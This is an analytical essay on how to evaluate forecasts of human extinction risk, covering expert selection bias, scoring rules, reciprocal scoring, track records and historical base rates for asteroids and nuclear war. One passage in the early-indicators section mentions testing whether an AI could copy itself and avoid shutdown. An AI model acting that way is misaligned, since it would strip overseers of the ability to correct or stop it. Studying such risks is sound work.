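People who think extinction is likely have more reason to make a career of studying it. Suppose 1,000 researchers look at the same evidence, and 800 conclude that the risk is 0.5% while 200 conclude that it is 6%. If half of the 200 enter the field and only 20 of the 800 do, the field will have 100 people at 6% and 20 at 0.5%. Its median estimate will be 6%, although the median among all 1,000 researchers was 0.5%. The 6% estimate may still be right, since the 200 may have understood the evidence better, but the agreement among specialists adds nothing to the case for it.

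The tournament showed signs of this. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Preventing extinction is a prominent cause in that movement.

Selection can also make specialists too calm. Researchers who fear a technology may refuse to work on it or quit, and those who remain have salaries and reputations tied to its success. Some of the tournament's AI experts worked in industry, so both kinds of selection could have affected the same small sample.

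It also matters who agrees to answer and who finishes. Commenters on the announcement point to dropout rates of 51% for the experts and 19% for the superforecasters. The final median is too high if the experts who left were those who found the topic far-fetched, and too low if they were the most worried and had more urgent things to do. One commenter suspected that the experts who signed up were unusually open to strange ideas, and suggested recruiting equally busy academics from unrelated fields to see whether those who accept also give high estimates. That comparison would separate the effect of volunteering from the effect of knowing the field.

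The net effect of incentives is just as hard to judge. Funding for research on extinction depends on people taking the danger seriously, which is a reason to give a higher estimate, but scientists who talk about the end of the world can lose the respect of colleagues, which is a reason to give a lower one in public. Superforecasters earned their reputation partly by not falling for dramatic predictions, and if extinction happened, no one would be left to criticize them for underestimating the risk.

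Superforecasters' experience may mislead them too. Most of the evidence for their skill comes from questions about the next two years, when "nothing dramatic will happen" is usually a good forecast. That forecast is much less reliable over a century, or for a technology without precedent. Superforecasters are also a small community who often discuss forecasts with each other, so 89 of them provide far fewer than 89 independent opinions.

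Those are all reasons the superforecasters' estimates might be too low, but they could also be too high. A generalist who doesn't know how hard it is to make and spread a pathogen may assume it is easy. One commenter who had read the superforecasters' arguments about nuclear war thought their 0.074% estimate for extinction was too high, and extinction would require a war to leave fewer than 5,000 of eight billion people alive. The superforecasters also gave their answers as percentages, which may have pushed small numbers up.

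We don't know how large any of these biases are, so we can't use them to decide which group to believe. The groups' track records don't help much so far either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the groups were about equally accurate on short-range questions, and that accuracy had no clear link with views on extinction.

Scoring people by their distance from the AI safety field also has a practical difficulty, because some sceptics have already considered and rejected that standard. The researchers asked the sceptics in the smaller project what they would do if at least three of five named AI safety researchers halved their own estimates of the risk. Seven of the nine who answered wouldn't have changed their forecasts.

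### Asking less of expert opinion

An evaluator could accept any estimate within the experts' range instead of requiring a single number. A range between the two medians, 1% to 6%, would at least be neutral about the weekend course. But the college graduates surveyed alongside the tournament would pass without any training if they answered in percentages, and fail badly if they answered in odds.

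It is also unclear why the range should stop at the medians. The tournament's 95% confidence intervals, which some commenters noticed were quite narrow, with the top only two to five times the bottom, describe uncertainty about each group's median estimate, not about the risk. Individual estimates varied much more. By the end of the smaller project, they ran from 0.0001% to 55% for existential catastrophe from AI, and a range that wide would include almost any estimate.

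A better range would come from the evidence rather than a headcount. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates this with a die. You know that at least one side has a star, and up to four might. You might give 1/6 as your confidence that a star *will* come up, and 4/6 as your confidence that one *could*. The gap between these numbers reflects how much you don't know, which a single probability would leave out. For extinction, the lower number would be what the evidence supports and the upper number what it doesn't rule out. A participant could then do well by giving a wide range for good reasons. Someone would still have to decide what the evidence rules out, though, and the sceptics and the concerned group would probably decide differently.

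Another option is to keep the experts' ranking of the risks and ignore the numbers. For extinction by 2100, the superforecasters put AI first (0.38%), followed by nuclear weapons (0.074%), engineered pathogens (0.01%) and natural events such as asteroid strikes (0.0043%). Toby Ord's estimates cover a slightly longer period and use a broader definition of catastrophe. They are far higher for AI (10%) and engineered pandemics (3.3%), but not much higher for nuclear war (0.1%). Both rankings have AI at the top and natural risks at or near the bottom, but they differ in the middle. The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about seven times as likely as engineered pathogens to cause extinction, while Ord thinks the risk from engineered pandemics is 33 times the risk from nuclear war.

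The ranking of risks also depends on which outcome people forecast. For a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, the superforecasters ranked nuclear weapons first, at 4%, and AI second, at 2.13%. So two participants who rank nuclear war and AI differently may have different events in mind.

Experts and superforecasters agreed more about priorities than about probabilities. The tournament's organisers asked them how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks. Both before and after the tournament, both groups gave AI the largest share, although their estimates of how likely AI was to cause extinction differed eightfold. (When asked to divide $50 billion in a world that had spent nothing yet, the superforecasters ended up ranking nuclear risk slightly ahead of AI.) If a programme aims to change where people would put the next dollar, this ranking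 is a more usable benchmark than either group's median probability. But a ranking can't be used to detect exaggeration, because a lecture that makes people multiply every probability by ten leaves the order unchanged.

The remaining option is to use the experts to check people's reasons. Participants could write down the best arguments on each side, as the 22 did at the end of their project, and people who hold each view could judge whether the summary is fair. For AI, a good summary would include both the speed of recent progress and the difficulty of killing people in remote places. Participants who can give only one side's arguments have probably had a one-sided course, whatever their final estimate.

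An evaluator can also ask what would change a participant's mind, and then check the arithmetic. The concerned participant in the example above gave a 31.5% chance that testers would find the dangerous abilities. The estimate before knowing the answer should be the average of the two possible later estimates, weighted by their probabilities:

$$0.315 \times 30.5\% + 0.685 \times 19.4\% = 22.9\%,$$

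which is what the participant said. If someone at 5% would go up to 10% on hearing one answer and stay at 5% on hearing the other, the 5% is already too low by their own reasoning.

Neither check requires deciding whether the superforecasters or the experts are right. This also limits the checks, because people who estimate 0.12% and people who estimate 20% could both pass. Fluent participants could also pass by learning arguments that had no effect on their estimates.

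Larger and more regular panels may improve all three of these uses. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute announced a panel of 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and AI policy, who answer questions roughly once a month. Because the panel spans several fields, an evaluator can see whether a view is common among experts or confined to one profession. Regular questions also show how quickly the benchmark changes. If the panel's median doubled between a course and its follow-up six months later, participants who hadn't changed their minds would appear to have become less accurate, and the evaluator would need to score them against the panel's median on the day they answered.

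## Can forecasting records show whose estimate to trust?

The superforecasters put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 1% and the experts put it at 6%, and we can't tell who is right from either group's credentials. An evaluator might compare how accurate they have been on other questions, but would need a fair way to compare their records and some reason to think that people who forecast elections or oil prices well are also better at forecasting extinction.

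### Two ways to grade a forecast

A scoring rule turns a probability into a grade once we know the outcome. Let $p$ be the forecast, and let $x$ be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The two most common rules are the Brier score and the logarithmic score. Written as penalties, so that lower is better, they are

$$\text{Brier} = (p - x)^2, \qquad \text{Log} = -\ln(\text{probability given to what happened}).$$

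Suppose one forecaster gives a 1% chance that a river will flood a town this year, and another gives 5%.

| Forecast | Brier, no flood | Brier, flood | Log, no flood | Log, flood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 0.010 | 4.605 |
| 5% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.051 | 2.996 |

The higher forecast does slightly worse in a dry year and much better in a flood. Both rules are proper, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. Someone who believes the probability is 5% and says so expects a Brier penalty of 0.05 × 0.9025 + 0.95 × 0.0025 = 0.0475. Saying 1% instead would raise the expected penalty to 0.0491.

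Some sensible-looking rules lack this property. If the penalty were the distance between $p$ and $x$, the same person would expect to lose $0.05 + 0.9p$, which is lowest at $p = 0$, so they would do best to call the flood impossible. Seismologists have ranked earthquake models with a rule based on betting pools. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) proved that this rule isn't proper with three or more forecasters. When the other forecasts are too high on average, a forecaster can expect to gain by reporting a probability below the true one.

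The two proper rules also treat small probabilities differently, because the Brier score depends on differences and the log score on ratios. If the true probability of an earthquake is 0.1%, a forecast of zero gets a better Brier score on average than any forecast above 0.2%. Under the log score, a forecast of zero gets an infinite penalty if the earthquake happens.

Neither rule can motivate honest forecasts of extinction. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, compares the problem to asking employees how likely their firm is to go bankrupt and paying them for accuracy at the end of the quarter. If the firm fails, nobody gets paid, so employees do best by answering zero, whatever they believe. An evaluator therefore has to look at forecasters' records on other questions.

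### Forecasters F and G

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that forecasting records can't reveal a habit of overestimating tail risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who predict different sets of events. In each set the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and both forecasters know all of them. F always states the true probability. G does too, except that G gives 1% to any event whose true probability is lower, even if it is one in a million.

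F is better by construction. But to have a 95% chance of F scoring better, we would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts from each with the log score, and a trillion with the Brier score.

G's floor is $\varepsilon = 0.01$. Only a fraction $\varepsilon$ of events have true probabilities below the floor, and G loses very little on each of them. Averaged over all events, F's lead is of order $\varepsilon^2$ with the log score and $\varepsilon^3$ with the Brier score. Individual scores also vary by chance, with a variance of about 0.1, so detecting F's lead takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^4$ forecasts with the log score or $1/\varepsilon^6$ with the Brier score. Including constant factors, that is roughly 2 billion and 2 trillion forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that systematic overestimation of tail risks is "simply empirically undetectable".

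That conclusion depends on F and G answering different questions. Most of the luck then comes from which events each of them gets and how the likelier ones turn out. If they answer the same questions, they give identical forecasts for everything above 1%, so those scores cancel and only the events below 1% affect the comparison.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't work out this case, so the calculation that follows isn't theirs. It uses formulas from Serafini and colleagues for the mean and variance of the gap between two forecasters' scores on one event. Averaged over true probabilities from 0 to $\varepsilon$, the gap has these approximate values:

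| | Mean gap per event | Variance of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | $\varepsilon^2/3$ | $\varepsilon^3/3$ |
| Log | $\varepsilon/4$ | $\varepsilon/4$ |

For F to have a 95% chance of leading after $n$ events, F's expected lead has to be 1.645 standard deviations above zero. This requires

$$n = 1.645^2 \times \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{mean}^2},$$

which is $8.1/\varepsilon$ for the Brier score and $10.8/\varepsilon$ for the log score. With a floor of 1%, that means about 800 events (Brier) or 1,100 (log) with true probabilities below 1%. Since only one event in a hundred is that unlikely in Narayanan and Kapoor's mix, F and G would have to answer about 100,000 questions in all. This is still a lot, but it is at least a thousand times fewer than a hundred million.

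The formula approximates luck with a bell curve. The approximation is rough here because we would expect only four or five of the 800 to 1,100 unlikely events to happen, and luck in such small counts is lopsided. Correcting for this raises the 800 and 1,100 to about 1,000 and 1,400.

Larger errors can be detected with fewer forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor also mention a forecaster A who puts extinction from AI at 1% and a forecaster B who puts it at one in a million. Suppose A and B gave those same probabilities to each of 300 independent events, and none of them happened. That result had a 5% chance if A was right and was almost certain if B was right.

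### Many earthquakes, one extinction

The lower the floor, the more events it takes to expose it. If G's floor were one in a million, it would take around ten million events less likely than that, though the number that actually happen would stay at about four or five. *Comparing tail forecasts* (Coelho, 2026) proves a similar result for forecasts that give a range instead of a probability, such as the range that should contain tomorrow's stock return 99% of the time. The evidence comes from how often the outcome falls outside the range, so ten thousand days of 99% forecasts provide little more than a hundred useful observations.

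Earthquake forecasters can collect enough cases by dividing a region into thousands of small cells and forecasting each one, but Serafini and colleagues show that the evidence still builds up slowly. In their example, one forecast gives each of 10,000 cells a 0.1% chance of an earthquake, which implies about 10 cells with earthquakes. A rival forecast gives each cell a third of that chance, which implies about 3. An evaluator would need to see more than 12 cells with earthquakes to be reasonably confident in the first forecast, and fewer than 2 to be reasonably confident in the second. Whichever forecast is right, the count will usually fall in between and leave the question open.

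We have only one century in which to test the experts' 6% estimate of extinction risk against the superforecasters' 1%. If we could watch 150 independent copies of this century, about nine would end in extinction by the experts' estimate and one or two by the superforecasters'. The log score would then have at least a 95% chance of favouring the right group, so the difference between the estimates wouldn't be especially hard to detect statistically with that many cases.

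An evaluator could still find out whether someone overestimates the probability of earthquakes, plane crashes and other rare events with enough recorded cases to check against. Using this to correct their estimate of extinction would require assuming that they misjudge extinction in the same way. Someone who overestimates the risk of plane crashes because they are vivid might well underestimate the risk of extinction because it is hard to imagine.

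### When a short record misleads

A record with too few disasters can also make the worse forecaster look better. In the stock example, the scoring rule penalises wide ranges as well as misses, so the forecaster with the narrower range leads every day until the market moves sharply. Coelho finds that this lead can be significant on a standard statistical test even when it doesn't reflect skill, because the scores hardly vary while nothing goes wrong. Coelho compared risk models for seven stock indices over 250-day periods. The ranking was reversed on the remaining days for 18.4% of the significant results that favoured the less cautious model, compared with 6.9% of those that favoured the more cautious one.

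After a disaster, people make the mistake of looking for whoever predicted it. Someone who predicts a financial crash every year will be right eventually. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) describes research on the Wall Street Journal's survey of economic forecasters, where those who were more accurate about extreme outcomes tended to be less accurate overall. The person who predicted the last catastrophe may therefore be a poor guide to the next. To judge them fairly, we would also need to count the catastrophes they predicted that never happened.

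Scoring has a deeper problem when a forecast covers every possible size of disaster, such as every possible death toll of the next pandemic. Suppose a forecaster takes an ordinary forecast and mixes in, with a weight of one in a billion, a second distribution in which enormous death tolls are far more likely. The expected score hardly changes, but the second distribution determines the probabilities of the most extreme outcomes. In *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) prove that under any proper scoring rule, forecasts can differ in this way by arbitrarily large amounts and still have almost the same expected score. Their result concerns whole distributions, so it doesn't contradict the calculation for yes-or-no questions. But a long record of good forecasts about the size of ordinary epidemics could be very weak evidence that someone is right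 about the worst one.

### The first 38 answers from the tournament

The 2022 tournament included short-range questions partly so that researchers could check whether accurate forecasters shared a particular view of extinction risk. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) analyses those 38.

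Both groups underestimated progress in AI. The table shows the probabilities they gave to what happened on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
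| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These results favor the experts, but less clearly than they first appear to, because one surprise, that AI improved much faster than expected, largely explains all four. Multiplying the four probabilities in each column implies that the experts gave the whole set of results about 65 times the probability that the superforecasters did, but that calculation assumes the results were independent.

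The superforecasters came closer on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The superforecasters expected less change than the experts in each of these cases, which made their forecasts less accurate on AI but more accurate on climate technology.

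Overall the two groups were almost equally accurate. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, only 0.18 standard deviations separated the best group of participants from the worst, a difference that could easily be chance. The questions weren't easy for everyone, though. The educated members of the public who answered them scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile.

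Individual forecasters did no better than either of two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts did much better than a typical individual, but still didn't beat the trend algorithm. The institute explains that many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. This is a good reason not to read too much into short-range scores, since a forecaster who always predicts "no change" would also be right about extinction until it happened.

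Short-range accuracy had almost no correlation with estimates of long-range risk, perhaps partly because there were only 38 questions. *The forecasting proficiency test*, an article by a participant in the project that first identified superforecasters, says it takes about 100 questions to tell reliably accurate forecasters from lucky ones. With only 38, luck has a large effect on the scores, which would hide a modest correlation.

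A strong correlation wouldn't show whose estimate to trust either. Narayanan and Kapoor ask what we should think if someone with an excellent record on elections announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year. Few people would start to expect aliens, because skill at predicting elections has so little to do with them. Extinction is a less extreme case because it depends partly on politics and technology, which good forecasters know something about, but nobody has measured how much of their skill carries over to predicting it.

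More of the questions will be resolved in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he has, the experts will have given the outcome nine times the probability that the superforecasters did. If he hasn't, the superforecasters will have given it only 1.09 times the probability that the experts did (99% against 91%). The result could therefore support the experts much more strongly than the superforecasters.

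### Grading forecasts against other forecasts

Reciprocal scoring is meant to reward accuracy without waiting for the outcome. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing strong forecasters into two teams and asking each person to predict the other team's median, with larger prizes for closer predictions. The tournament rewarded its long-range forecasts this way.

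Forecasters who are rewarded for predicting each other's answers can still have a reason to predict the truth. The paper gives an example in which three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, must estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win only if they all give the same number. They could settle on zero with no effort, on 100 million after a quick search, or on 500 million after careful modelling. But if Bob and Charlie know that one of the group always does the careful work, and believe that careful work leads everyone to the same answer, their best strategy is to do it too.

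More formally, suppose a forecaster cares about the truth with weight $\alpha$ and about the prize with weight $\pi$. The best forecast is

$$f = \frac{\alpha \times (\text{own best estimate}) + \pi \times (\text{expected average of the others})}{\alpha + \pi}.$$

If everyone's information is unbiased, a forecaster has no reason to expect the others' estimates to be higher or lower than the forecaster's own best estimate. The two terms are then equal, so the forecaster does best by reporting honestly.

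Shared errors break this argument. Let the truth be $\theta$, and suppose everyone's information is off by the same amount $b$, plus some individual noise $n_i$. The distance that determines forecaster $i$'s prize is

$$f_i - \bar f = (\theta + b + n_i) - (\theta + b + \bar n) = n_i - \bar n.$$

The shared error $b$ has cancelled out, so the forecasters could all be wrong by a factor of a hundred and still collect their prizes. More effort would bring their estimates closer together but would not reduce $b$.

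Someone who notices the error has a reason to keep quiet about it. If a forecaster believes the risk of extinction is 1%, expects the other team to say 5%, and cares nine times as much about the prize as about the truth, their best answer is 0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 5% = 4.6%. Karger and colleagues reply that forecasters with strong records have little reason to expect bias from each other. That is reasonable for questions like those on which they earned their records, but it is disputed whether the records apply to extinction.

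The same incentive applies to knowledge that few people have. Lehmann gives the example of a game that rewards two players for describing a picture in the same words. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx should write "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species. Karger and colleagues think large teams can reduce the problem. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding a piece of information, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. A larger team wouldn't help with an insight that most forecasters find and then dismiss as far-fetched.

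The method did well in an experiment. In June 2021, 1,284 people forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, such as Covid-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. Some could win a prize for accuracy, some could win one for matching a panel of superforecasters, and the rest had no incentive to be accurate. On the main measure of error, where lower is better, the median was −0.53 for people rewarded for accuracy, −0.52 for people rewarded for matching the panel, and −0.34 for the others. (On a second measure, which used their full range of forecasts, those rewarded for matching the panel did slightly worse than those rewarded for accuracy.)

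Lehmann points out, though, that participants were predicting the answers of superforecasters, not of each other, and the superforecasters turned out to be more accurate than the participants on these questions. The experiment therefore shows that people forecast well when they try to match accurate forecasters, and for extinction we don't know which forecasters are accurate. Lehmann also reports more encouraging evidence from Pavel Atanasov and colleagues, who found that scoring people against a combination of others' forecasts improved their judgments of low-probability events about as much as Brier scoring did. But after reviewing more than 25 methods of this general kind, Lehmann concludes that there is too little evidence to recommend using them in practice.

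Publishing the tournament's results may make reciprocal scoring less useful next time. Narayanan and Kapoor expect future participants to start from the published medians, because those are the obvious guess about what others will say. Estimates could then converge without anyone having learned anything about extinction. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) supports reciprocal scoring but acknowledges that agreement between teams may reflect shared misconceptions. It recommends trusting such scores only where they also show some statistical value, for example by predicting things that researchers can check.

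### Weighting experts by questions with known answers

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who works on risk analysis, developed a different approach. Analysts test experts by asking them to estimate quantities in their own field whose true values the analysts already know or will soon learn. For each quantity, an expert gives three values, which the truth should fall below 5%, 50% and 95% of the time. The analysts use the results to decide how much weight to give each expert's opinion on the question they want to answer.

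The three values divide the possible answers into four bands. For a calibrated expert, the truth should fall into these bands 5, 45, 45 and 5% of the time. If $p_i$ are those expected shares and $s_i$ are the shares an expert actually gets on $N$ questions, the calibration score is the probability that a calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance, which is approximately

$$C = P\left(\chi^2_3 \ge 2N \sum_{i=1}^{4} s_i \ln \frac{s_i}{p_i}\right).$$

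Here are three experts who each answer 20 questions:

| True answers in each band | Outside the expert's 90% range | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 9, 9, 1 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 2, 8, 8, 2 | 4 | 0.62 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 10 | 0.0001 |

The analysts multiply this score by a measure of how narrow the expert's ranges are, because an expert could always be right by giving a range from zero to infinity. They can also drop experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off. The third expert in the table would have almost no influence.

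There is support for the general idea of giving more weight to forecasters who have been accurate in the past. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* finds that personality and ability tests help predict who will forecast well when people have little track record, but that the track record becomes the better predictor as it grows. Its results can also help set weights for combining forecasts. However, people's past and future questions in the study came from the same forecasting competitions.

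Cooke's method assumes that experts who do well on the test questions will also do well on the target question. This is plausible if the test concerns past eruptions and the target is the next eruption of a similar volcano. For extinction, analysts have to choose which test questions are relevant, and their choice could determine the answer. If they used all 38 of the tournament's resolved questions, the two groups would probably get similar weights, and the result would be close to an average of their estimates. If they used only the four AI results and weighted each group by the probability it had assigned to those results, the experts would get nearly all the weight. Using the questions about hydrogen and carbon capture would instead give the superforecasters more weight.

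It would be a stretch to trust the experts' estimate of extinction because of their results on the AI questions, since predicting how fast AI improves is different from predicting what it will do to us. Those questions are arguably the most relevant, though, because both groups think AI is the most likely cause of extinction.

### Early indicators

An evaluator can test parts of the forecast instead of the forecaster. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock suggest breaking a distant risk into events that will resolve within a few years and would change people's minds about the risk. These events are good indicators if they are closely related to the long-range outcome but not to each other, so that each adds new information.

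The paper proposes measuring how useful an indicator is by asking forecasters for the probability of the outcome $X$ if the indicator $A$ occurs and if it doesn't ($A'$). Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, the formula is

$$\text{Evidence ratio} = \frac{|\text{mean } p(X \mid A) - \text{mean } p(X \mid A')|}{\text{average of the two standard deviations}}.$$

Suppose forecasters give catastrophe an average probability of 12% if an AI system passes some test and 4% if it doesn't, with standard deviations of 5 and 3 points. The averages differ by 8 points and the mean standard deviation is 4 points, so the ratio is 2. For a useless indicator, such as whether the Boston Red Sox win the World Series, the ratio is close to zero.

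The most informative indicators tend to be events that almost certainly won't happen. The paper's example is a Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo, which would greatly raise the probability of nuclear extinction but has less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening. Naval skirmishes in the South China Sea are much more likely, at perhaps 1 to 10%, but would barely change the long-range estimate. Useful indicators have to fall between these extremes, and there may not be many.

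A high evidence ratio also shows only that forecasters believe an indicator matters. They could all be wrong, and events in the next few years might not reveal the mistake. For example, the sceptic and the concerned participant who considered whether AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown could both predict the test result perfectly. Their estimates of extinction risk would still differ by a factor of about 100 or more, because they disagree about what the result means for that risk.

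Indicators are more useful for checking whether people respond to evidence. The organisers of the weekend course could ask each participant to choose an indicator and write down in advance how they would react to it. Someone who puts the risk at 5% might give the indicator a 40% chance of occurring, and say they would move to 8% if it occurred and 3% if it didn't (a weighted average of 5%). If it occurs a year later and they still say 5%, they have ignored evidence they considered important. If they say 20%, the organisers should ask what else they learned that year, because the indicator accounts for only 3 of the 15 points.

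## Can history and models supply the missing frequency?

An evaluator who can't decide which forecasters to trust could try to estimate the probability from how often the event has happened, as insurers do with house fires. Catastrophes have happened rarely or never, but a long record of smaller events, combined with some physics, can sometimes substitute for the missing data. How well this works depends heavily on the hazard.

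### Asteroids, the best case

Small asteroids hit the Earth fairly often, and telescopes can find the larger ones while they are still in space. Astronomers estimate how many there are of each size, correct for those their surveys miss, and multiply by the chance that an object on such an orbit hits the Earth. *NEOMOD 3* (2024), a model of this kind, gives the following averages:

| Diameter | Average time between impacts | Chance per century |
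|---|---|---|
| Over 140 m | 20,000 years | 0.5% |
| Over 1 km | 640,000 years | 0.016% |
| Over 5 km | About 33 million years | 0.0003% |

*Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (Nugent, Andersen and colleagues, 2025) starts from an earlier version of the model and simulates 150 years of orbits for five million asteroids larger than 140 m. Three of them hit the Earth. Scaled to the 22,800 such asteroids that probably exist, that result implies a 0.9% chance of an impact per century. With two or four hits, the estimate would have been 0.6% or 1.2%. The estimates the paper collects, dating back to 1941, all lie within a factor of 50 of each other. The public's answers differed far more, by a factor of 750,000 between two question formats.

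The long-run frequency still isn't quite the probability for this century, because astronomers have found about half of the asteroids over 140 m and none of those has a meaningful chance of hitting us. Nugent and colleagues note that leaving them out would cut the probability by 38 to 55%, which would bring 0.9% down to between 0.4 and 0.6%. A participant who answered with half the historical rate might therefore know more than one who gave the exact rate.

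Models and observations also give different impact rates for small asteroids. *NEOMOD 3* implies that one over 10 m wide arrives about every 40 years, while fireball records suggest one every 10. Cheng and Scolnic (2026), in *Asteroids Impacting the Solar System Planets and the Moon. II*, converted four sets of observations to a common scale and got rates between 2.2 and 21 times those in their own simulations. They suspect that comets missing from the models explain part of the gap. The error may not apply to large asteroids, because *NEOMOD 3* calibrates its sizes on objects over 100 m wide and extrapolates to smaller ones. But estimates for large asteroids have also changed. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, list an older estimate of one impact over 5 km every 6 million years, more than five times the rate in the table.

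The frequency of large volcanic eruptions is harder to estimate. The same list has two estimates for eruptions of over 1,000 cubic kilometres, one every 1.1 million years and one every 17,000 years, which differ by a factor of 65.

Even a perfect estimate of how often large asteroids hit Earth wouldn't give us the probability of human extinction. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that we can estimate how often an asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs arrives, but have no data on whether humanity would manage to deflect it.

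### What eighty quiet years show

Historians know of many epidemics, but the worst ones are few, and their victims had no vaccines and couldn't carry the disease across the world in a day. One could try to extrapolate from the common small outbreaks to the rare huge ones. titotal does this for terrorism, using a study of over 13,000 attacks. The death tolls follow a power law, in which attacks with ten times as many deaths are rarer by a constant factor. Extending this pattern to the whole human population gives a 3 in a billion chance that a terrorist attack causes extinction in the next 50 years.

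titotal advises against taking this number seriously. The data cover three orders of magnitude and the extrapolation covers another seven. The exponent of the power law also varied between 1.5 and 3 over the years of the study, and over seven orders of magnitude that difference changes the answer by a factor of about 30 billion. Anyone who extended a line from ordinary flu seasons to the end of humanity would face the same difficulty.

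No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so the record offers no trend to extrapolate for nuclear war. If the probability of nuclear war is $h$ in every year, the chance of 80 years without one is $(1-h)^{80}$.

| Annual probability | Chance of 80 quiet years | Probability over a century |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.45 | 63% |
| 0.1% | 0.92 | 9.5% |
| 0.01% | 0.99 | 1.0% |

Eighty years without a catastrophe are about twice as likely at a rate of 0.1% a year as at 1%, so they are modest evidence for the lower rate. They hardly help distinguish 0.1% from 0.01%. Someone who starts out equally confident in all three rates should, after seeing this record, give a 19% probability to the 1% rate, 39% to the 0.1% rate and 42% to the 0.01% rate. Their average estimate falls only from 0.37% to 0.23% a year, and four-fifths of the new estimate comes from the 1% rate, even though they now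 consider that rate the least likely of the three.

The record is evidence against very high rates. If the annual probability were above 3.7%, 80 years without a catastrophe would have had less than a 5% chance. But 3.7% a year implies a 98% chance of at least one catastrophe in a century, so the record rules out few estimates that people hold. Ruling out 1% a year by the same standard would take about 300 years without a catastrophe, and ruling out 0.1% would take about 3,000.

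The danger also varied from year to year. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite John F. Kennedy's view that the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis were "somewhere between one out of three and even". If one in three was right and every other year was safe, the world still had a two-in-three chance of getting through all 80 years. Avoiding nuclear war for that long is only 1.5 times as likely if the crisis carried no risk than if Kennedy's lower figure was right. That evidence is much too weak to show whether Kennedy was wrong or the world was lucky.

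### Two hundred thousand years without extinction

A longer record can narrow the range of plausible frequencies much further. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use the survival of *Homo sapiens* for at least 200,000 years. If natural causes such as asteroids, eruptions and disease caused extinction at a constant rate $\mu$, the chance of surviving $t$ years would be $e^{-\mu t}$. They then look for rates high enough to make our survival implausible.

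| Record | Chance of surviving that long | Annual rate at which this holds | Rate per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | One in a million | 1 in 14,000 | 0.7% |
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | One in ten | 1 in 87,000 | 0.1% |
| The genus *Homo*, 2 million years | One in ten | 1 in 870,000 | 0.01% |

The first row is a nearly certain upper bound, and the other two are tighter but less secure. All three cover natural hazards that nobody has thought of yet, which a sum of known hazards would miss. They also fit other evidence. The highest estimate for mammals is about 1.8 extinctions per species per million years, well below the first two bounds, and the fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years. So if a participant gives natural causes a 2% chance of ending humanity this century, an evaluator can call that too high without knowing the true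 probability.

The bound applies only to dangers that have stayed the same or declined. Nuclear weapons have existed for about 80 of those 200,000 years, so the rest of the record contains no information about them, and the same is true of engineered viruses and AI. The bound still helps a little when modern conditions change a natural danger. Someone who thinks that a natural disease, spread by modern air travel, has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year must also believe that modern conditions have made natural disease at least 14 times as dangerous, or 870 times on the tightest bound.

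Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suspect that the newer dangers are greater. If Kennedy's lower figure was right, and one nuclear war in a thousand would end humanity, the risk of human extinction in 1962 was more than four times their loosest bound. But the one-in-a-thousand figure is an assumption that no record of past wars could confirm.

### Does survival count as evidence?

If humanity had died out, nobody would be here to count the years, and some researchers think this undermines estimates of extinction risk based on how long we have survived. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, argue that even if cosmic disasters sterilised the average neighbourhood of space every 10,000 years, any observers would still find themselves in a place that had so far escaped. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, conclude that estimates based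 on past frequencies systematically understate the risk of catastrophes that destroy their observers.

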